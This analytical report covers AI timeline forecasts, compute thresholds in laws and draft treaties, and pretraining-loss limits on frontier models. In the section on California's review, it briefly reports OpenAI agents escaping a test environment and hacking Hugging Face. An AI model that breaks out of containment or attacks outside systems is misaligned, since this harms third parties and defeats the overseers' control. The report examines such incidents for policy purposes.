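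He assumed that a million times the research effort would make algorithmic progress only ten times as fast, because experiments need compute as well as ideas. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of algorithmic progress comes to five orders of magnitude, which the automated researchers would achieve in one year.

Superintelligence might require much more than that, or much less. Aschenbrenner notes that about five orders of magnitude separated the preschooler from the high-school student, and asks readers to imagine the same jump starting from an expert. The school ages were impressions of models that people had used, but no such model exists yet for this last step.

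### How the forecasts have fared

People who expected fast progress have made more accurate forecasts than those who didn't, however weak their thresholds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress.

| Outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
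| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, 2024) | September 2026 |

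Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most, as was the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

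The misses are less independent than the length of the list suggests, because a single acceleration can make many forecasts too slow at once. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between it and the older trend. Most of these forecasts also concern scores and revenue, so they test how fast AI is improving, not how much it has to improve to reach human level.

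The group behind *AI 2027* first moved its dates later and then moved them earlier again. Its *AI Futures Model* of December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the forecasters gave the most weight to uplift, the boost that AI gives to the work of AI developers. They preferred it partly because they found it easier to decide what level of uplift corresponds to an automated coder than to decide what time horizon or revenue does. In effect, they had come to see the choice of endpoint as a weakness of the time-horizon method.

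In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that the use of AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before the update, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

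All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. That range is narrow, but several of the methods extrapolate the same recent speed-up, much of it measured or reported at a single company.

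### Whether a good date vindicates the mapping

If a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* will have picked the right year. That would be good evidence for their shared belief that existing methods would keep improving quickly enough to automate AI research. It would be much weaker evidence for the school-age comparison or for either time-horizon threshold.

Lifland and colleagues have returned to their earlier date of 2027, but much of their reasoning has changed. The new date is based mainly on measured and reported speed-ups in research. A speed-up of this size was very unlikely under their existing model, and they suggest several explanations for the error but reach no strong conclusion.

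The scenario's compute figures support the same conclusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined that a leading company, which was building enormous data centres in late 2025, would use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train its model Agent-1. The largest known training run by mid-2026 used an eighth of that. A developer may have kept a larger run secret. If not, AI has nearly kept up with the scenario on far less training compute, and judging the compute figures by the pace of events would overstate their accuracy.

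The time-horizon thresholds can be tested more directly. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to three hours in April 2026, doubling every four months. Starting from the same point, the steady curve in the table above gives 2.2 hours for April 2026 and the accelerating one gives 2.9, too small a difference to choose between them. Todd thinks his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 is on track. From six hours, Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is more than five doublings away, and Lifland's of ten years is nearly twelve. To reach Jurkovic's by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double about every two months, and to reach Lifland's, about every month. If superhuman coders arrive in 2027 without growth that fast, the thresholds will have been too high even though the date was right.

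## Compute thresholds in law and in proposed treaties

Lawmakers have also set thresholds for training compute, mostly without claiming to know how much human-level AI needs. Since 2023 the European Union, the US government, California and New York have each set a threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers whose models exceed it have to follow extra rules. Some proposed treaties would go further and ban training above a set amount to prevent superintelligence. Such a ban depends much more than the existing rules do on how well training compute predicts ability.

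### Lines that trigger scrutiny

| Law | Line | What a developer has to do above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, manage its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework |
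| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | For large companies, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, based on, for instance, its benchmark results or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. The Act's preamble describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

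When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It said that such models could pose systemic risks and that nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough. That is a good reason to examine them, but not an estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model then known had used in training. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and it also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The order gives no reason for any of these figures, which were to apply only until the Commerce Department could define something better.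 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after California's legislators had borrowed the 10²⁶ threshold.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but mostly requires disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

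California's compute threshold also serves to pick out large companies. In mid-2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups. According to the National Law Review, the final law applies its most demanding rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened, had also favoured combining compute with other measures.

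### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and so, roughly, with risk. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when no benchmark scores exist, and outsiders can check the figure against records of chips and cloud computing. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only to decide which models a regulator should be told about and test. The test results would determine what precautions the developer has to take. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to revise the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed.

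Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published a much more sceptical essay the same year, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that better data, further training and techniques applied while a model is running let smaller models do what once required larger ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Some of her examples compare models by parameter count instead of training compute, which makes them weaker evidence against a threshold in FLOP. Hooker also noted that no deployed model was known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule set there would not address any harm that existing models were doing. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to be updated as the field changed and to form part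 of a broader measure of risk.

Hooker's position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than their conclusions suggest. Hooker's objections seriously weaken the idea that risk begins at a particular quantity of compute, but Heim and Koessler don't hold that view. They treat the threshold as a filter for choosing which models to scrutinize. If the filter catches many harmless models, the result is little more than some extra paperwork and testing. It fails when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, and in 2024 there was little evidence about how often that would happen at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

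### Reasoning at run time and distillation

Reasoning models have since strengthened Hooker's point about compute spent after training. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them using a modest amount of compute to work out its answers, and 87.5% using 172 times as much. Its training compute was the same in both tests, and no legal threshold in the table counts the compute a model uses while answering.

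California's rule does cover the extra training that reasoning models go through. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material changes. A developer therefore can't get below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

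Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. The smaller model picks up abilities without repeating the work that produced them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its reasoning model R1. The distilled model scored 72.6% on a 2024 US mathematics competition, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, without distillation, scored 47%.

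Alibaba had trained the underlying Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, which is a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's. A mathematics competition is a narrow test, but the result shows that a model can fall well below both thresholds and still owe much of its skill to a more capable model.

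Legislators have tried to account for distillation. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. This adds very little, because a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters needs only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate 10 billion tokens. Most of the compute behind the synthetic data went into training the teacher. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed distillation more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

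A defender of thresholds could reply that the teacher model will usually have exceeded the threshold, so a regulator will already know about it. That knowledge helps if the same company makes both models, but much less if another developer copies the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

### Capable models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. They include some models that advanced the frontier, so this is the most direct evidence yet that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses important models. iFeng's Chinese-language summary, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that McCandlish thinks outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. He attributes much of the recent improvement to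 better algorithms and expects AI to help find more of them faster.

In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a correction by Mollick that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of those released in 2026 still didn't reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

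McCandlish did not give a total for each model or say which ones were above 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than that without contradicting the statement. He guessed that several versions of the smaller Opus used less. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov earlier estimated about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what was "probably Mythos 5", thirteen times California's threshold. So the disclosure is compatible with Anthropic having trained at least one very large model and many smaller ones.

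The smaller models might have learned from Mythos 5. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may be partly a distillation of it. If he is right, the low compute total for Opus understates the compute that went into its abilities, and a developer with no equivalent of Mythos could not match Opus with the same amount of compute. McCandlish's figures would then be evidence about distillation as well as better algorithms, and he has not published enough to separate the two.

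He also didn't say how Anthropic counts compute. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN, but it is still unclear which operations count. Developers can train with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, according to Nesov. California's law counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can therefore get the total wrong by a factor of four by assuming the wrong format.

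Other developers keep their totals secret, so nobody can say whether Anthropic is typical. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges he can't see their data. If he is right, the same threshold would cover more of their models than of Anthropic's.

### Moving the line

Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026. It proposed this around the time it called for new government powers over AI, as reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). McCandlish describes 10²⁶ as the starting point that Anthropic accepted when it supported SB 53, and expects a tenfold cut to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

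If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as several estimates suggest, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about two years of progress. More than three years have passed since Biden's order. At that rate, algorithms would now be about 30 times as efficient, so a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would need only about 3 × 10²⁴ today. To keep covering equally capable models, a regulator would have to set the threshold below the one Anthropic proposed.

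A regulator who wanted to cover only the leading companies would have to raise the threshold. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and rising investment could push more developers over 10²⁶ FLOP. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest existing run would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. These forecasts rely on estimates of past training compute, so they may be too high if other companies have also used less than outsiders assumed.

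David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same objection to Anthropic's number in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post, which says that Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill that "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is probably right if compute is the only test, since 10²⁵ FLOP gets cheaper every year. But a revenue test like California's would exempt most startups regardless of how much compute they used, so lawmakers could lower the compute threshold without regulating small companies.

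More models cross a fixed compute threshold as compute gets cheaper, while better algorithms make the models below it more capable. No single adjustment corrects for both trends, because the first requires raising the threshold and the second requires lowering it.

### California's review

SB 53 has a procedure for changing its compute threshold. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, an early version would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers were covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department must deliver the first set by 1 January 2027. It stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure.

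The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These are almost exactly the advantages Heim and Koessler claimed for compute. These criteria make it difficult to switch to the capability measures that McCandlish wants regulators to consider as well, because a developer can't test a model before training it. The same difficulty affects limits based on pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) considers in response to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

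Newsom has also started a wider review of California's approach. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) announces a report by the state's Government Operations Agency and outside experts. They recommend baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the legislature adopts all this, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold will matter less, because the baseline standards would also apply below it and the cap would depend on how AI is used rather than the amount of compute.

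Changing the compute threshold may not be enough, as one recent incident shows. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the compute threshold. But the law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a hack that hurts nobody could go unreported even if the model was far above 10²⁶ FLOP.

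### Caps meant to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

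The cap is about three times the training compute of GPT-3 and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. To enforce it, governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster would therefore be too slow to finish a forbidden run in a practical amount of time.

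Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it now, although they warn that advances in AI or in how developers build it could undermine this. This is a much stronger claim than any the legislators made. Regulators may overlook a model they should have tested if the EU's threshold is too high, whereas a treaty cap that is too high can allow someone to build superintelligence.

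A safe cap has to be lower than the minimum compute anyone would need to build superintelligence. Forecasters mostly estimate how much compute would be enough, which is easier to argue for but doesn't establish that minimum. Barnett's upper bound of 10³⁵ FLOP, for example, is compatible with a true requirement of 10³⁰ or 10²³ FLOP.

Comparison with the brain gives some reason to worry that the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is too high. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about that much computation in 32 years, before she adjusted the figure upwards. If her initial estimate is about right, people reach adult ability within the limit, though with help from whatever evolution built into the brain. Nobody knows how to train a machine that efficiently, and human ability is not superintelligence. But the cap wouldn't stop someone from developing a much better learning algorithm, so the draft also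 bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

Without that ban, the margin could disappear fairly quickly. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today uses 100 times the compute the cap allows. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, developers could reproduce the model under the cap in a little over four years. MIRI's much higher estimate of catch-up progress, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, would cut this to between 13 and 20 months. These times are for matching a current model; superintelligence would presumably take longer.

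*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which a system may run. The speed limit partly covers the compute that reasoning models use after training. The gap between the two training caps suggests that nobody has much evidence for where the danger starts.

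McCandlish's disclosure worried some supporters of such agreements. backslashN started a discussion whose main example was Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown in which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. The plan's safety depends on governments monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit those advances. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had expected and that a pause could not last as long.

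Nesov was less alarmed, because he thought a treaty should be judged by how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods have since become about three times as efficient. On those assumptions, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Even his lowered estimate for the Opus 4 models corresponds to about 25,000 H100s, more than 1,500 times as many as in the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

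## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on frontier models

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid one weakness of compute thresholds, which is that they don't account for better algorithms. When a better algorithm lets a developer build a stronger model with the same compute, the model usually predicts text better, so its loss is lower. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers use loss to set shared limits on their models, and published its own measurements.

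In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

### What OpenAI measured

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is calculated from the probability a model gives to each correct token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that this loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but finds that it matches perceived real-world performance surprisingly well.

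OpenAI calculated this loss for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance and Astra gave it 47%.

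These figures are for base models, before developers train them further with reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't lower its pretraining loss.

### What the post claims about intelligence

Pachocki argues that a model acquires intelligence by learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most AI methods harness this intelligence rather than create it. (Learning to predict data is equivalent to learning to compress it, because predictable text takes less space to store.) He therefore considers progress in prediction the key to understanding progress in AI.

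He also says that a model with a loss of about 0.76, which OpenAI had already built and used, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He forecasts "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how he chose that range. A loss of 0.69 means giving the correct token a typical probability of 50%, but there is no obvious reason why that should matter for anything except predicting code.

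Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes him alongside much warmer responses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's post the most important thing it had published in a while.

It is easier to estimate when models will reach Pachocki's range. If loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate of about 0.156 a year, the unreleased model's successors will enter the range in about two and a half months and leave it in four, between February and March 2027. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, they would enter it in 2028 and leave it in 2029. Both calculations give a date for a loss of 0.7, but Pachocki is still guessing what a model with that loss could do.

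### Why loss is an attractive measure

Loss has some advantages over benchmark scores. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, whereas loss can keep falling until only the unpredictable part of the text remains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that lower loss has come with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

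Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts. If reinforcement learning is itself risky, a warning beforehand is more useful than a test result afterwards. A fall in loss might also signal new abilities that nobody has designed a test for, though it wouldn't identify them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the most detailed reply to Pachocki. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also thinks loss reflects ability much better than training compute does. According to 机器之心, he expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, which is consistent with McCandlish's disclosure about Claude. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

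*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki himself listed: different developers' losses are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond to tests that call for a particular response, it misses improvements made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The last problem also affected the Direct Approach, which needed this minimum to calculate how close a model was to human text.

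Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve the comparison problem by building a shared test set. They worry less about where the floor is or which tests the loss corresponds to, because those questions matter for deciding when to slow down, and they think developers should slow down now. They are much more concerned about the advances outside pretraining.

### The fall in 2026

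METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), on 24 November. Ajeya Cotra, one of the contributors, had joined METR since writing Biological Anchors. The analysis fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a ratio between about four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

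Under an ordinary scaling law, we would instead expect each fall in loss to be smaller than the last, unless compute or efficiency grows faster than before.

OpenAI may have held back improvements to pretraining while it concentrated on reasoning models, and then introduced several together. The order of the releases gives this some support. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025. Some of the improvement in 2026 was therefore a return to a level OpenAI had already reached.

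The acceleration looks much smaller if we count only the best loss to date. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4.5, loss fell by about 0.114 over two to three years. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, it fell by another 0.115 in 21 months. The second fall was at most about 1.7 times as fast as the first, not seven times. But this comparison uses only three models and doesn't show how quickly the recent progress came. Nearly all of the second fall happened after GPT-5.5, within 2026, so delayed improvements would have to be large as well as numerous to explain it.

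AI might also be speeding up the research. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, perhaps as soon as 2027. He puts the avalanche in the future, which suggests he doesn't regard the 2026 fall in loss as its main part. The loss figures can't show whether AI contributed, because they would look the same whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

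Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code without making them better at everything else. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, GPT-4o's loss would look too high. This could make the loss curve after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't by itself produce a steep fall in 2026.

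Anthropic's data provide a partial check. On 4 December, Kaplan published the losses of the company's models on its own code. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026 and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of 0.043 a year. The later rate is probably too high, because it compares a released model with an unreleased one.

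METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that part of the difference arose because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had postponed its improvements. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that the two companies' loss levels can't be compared because each company used its own code. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 therefore doesn't mean that it predicted text better than Astra.

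### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The table gives some of his figures. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as released to the public, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

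| Model | Loss on the developer's own code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. OpenAI could report its losses to three decimal places, and METR could date the change in their trend to a particular month, but that precision doesn't help anyone judge how capable a model with a loss of 0.90 is.

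The index also doesn't rise at a constant rate as loss falls. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, it rose by 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. From o3 to Astra it rose by only 1.9 points, even though OpenAI had another year and a half to improve its reinforcement learning. If the index had kept rising at the earlier rate from o3, Astra would have scored about 200.

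In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss changed course in 2026 while Epoch AI's index and METR's own showed no matching break. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason, check their work or try again. Better use of these tokens can raise scores on benchmarks that don't limit output length, even when loss hardly changes. METR reviews notes of this kind less thoroughly than its research reports.

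OpenAI's figures fit the idea. Its index score rose 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. It then rose 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to Astra, while loss fell by 0.141. Better use of output could account for most of the rise up to o3, and better base models for much of the rise since. If so, the main source of the gains changed, which the index's steady rise would not show.

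A result from before OpenAI published its losses suggests the same thing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress on three had sped up when reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If the acceleration depended on using output freely, a test that restricts attempts and tools should show less of it. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. It also suggests that developers may not have trained models for such conditions.

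In a 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, the critic of Biological Anchors, noted that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was instead getting the same gain from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later.

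### How far a limit could slow progress

Comparisons between a few famous models could exaggerate the problem. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tested for it in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after its training, corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts the index score from loss and release date.

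The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. It implies that for models with the same loss, the index rises by 6.9 points a year. The total rise among the best open models is 13.3 points a year, so improvements that leave loss unchanged make up about 52% of the trend, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov used web text or a mixture of other data instead of code. This somewhat weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, though OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

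If the same holds for the leading companies, and Ivanov isn't confident that it does, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might well be smaller, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would probably spend more on reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that current base models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. Such a model could then help build smarter ones while its developer stayed within the limit. They also worry that companies might discover better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended and make up much of the lost time.

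### Gaming the number

A company could make a model look worse at prediction without making it less useful. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text, yet it might be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained a model to predict several tokens at once, because the company might have good technical reasons.

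机器之心 lists more realistic examples from Kaplan. A developer could (1) change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines near the end of pretraining, (2) add other training objectives, or (3) neglect the format of the test's text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

No customer pays for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by letting it rise. To lower a model's score on a broad capability index, the company would have to make the product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie. This argument is strongest for a limit that companies want to evade. It doesn't count against loss as an internal measure, since a developer trying to improve its models has no reason to mislead itself.

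### Whether the limit would make training riskier

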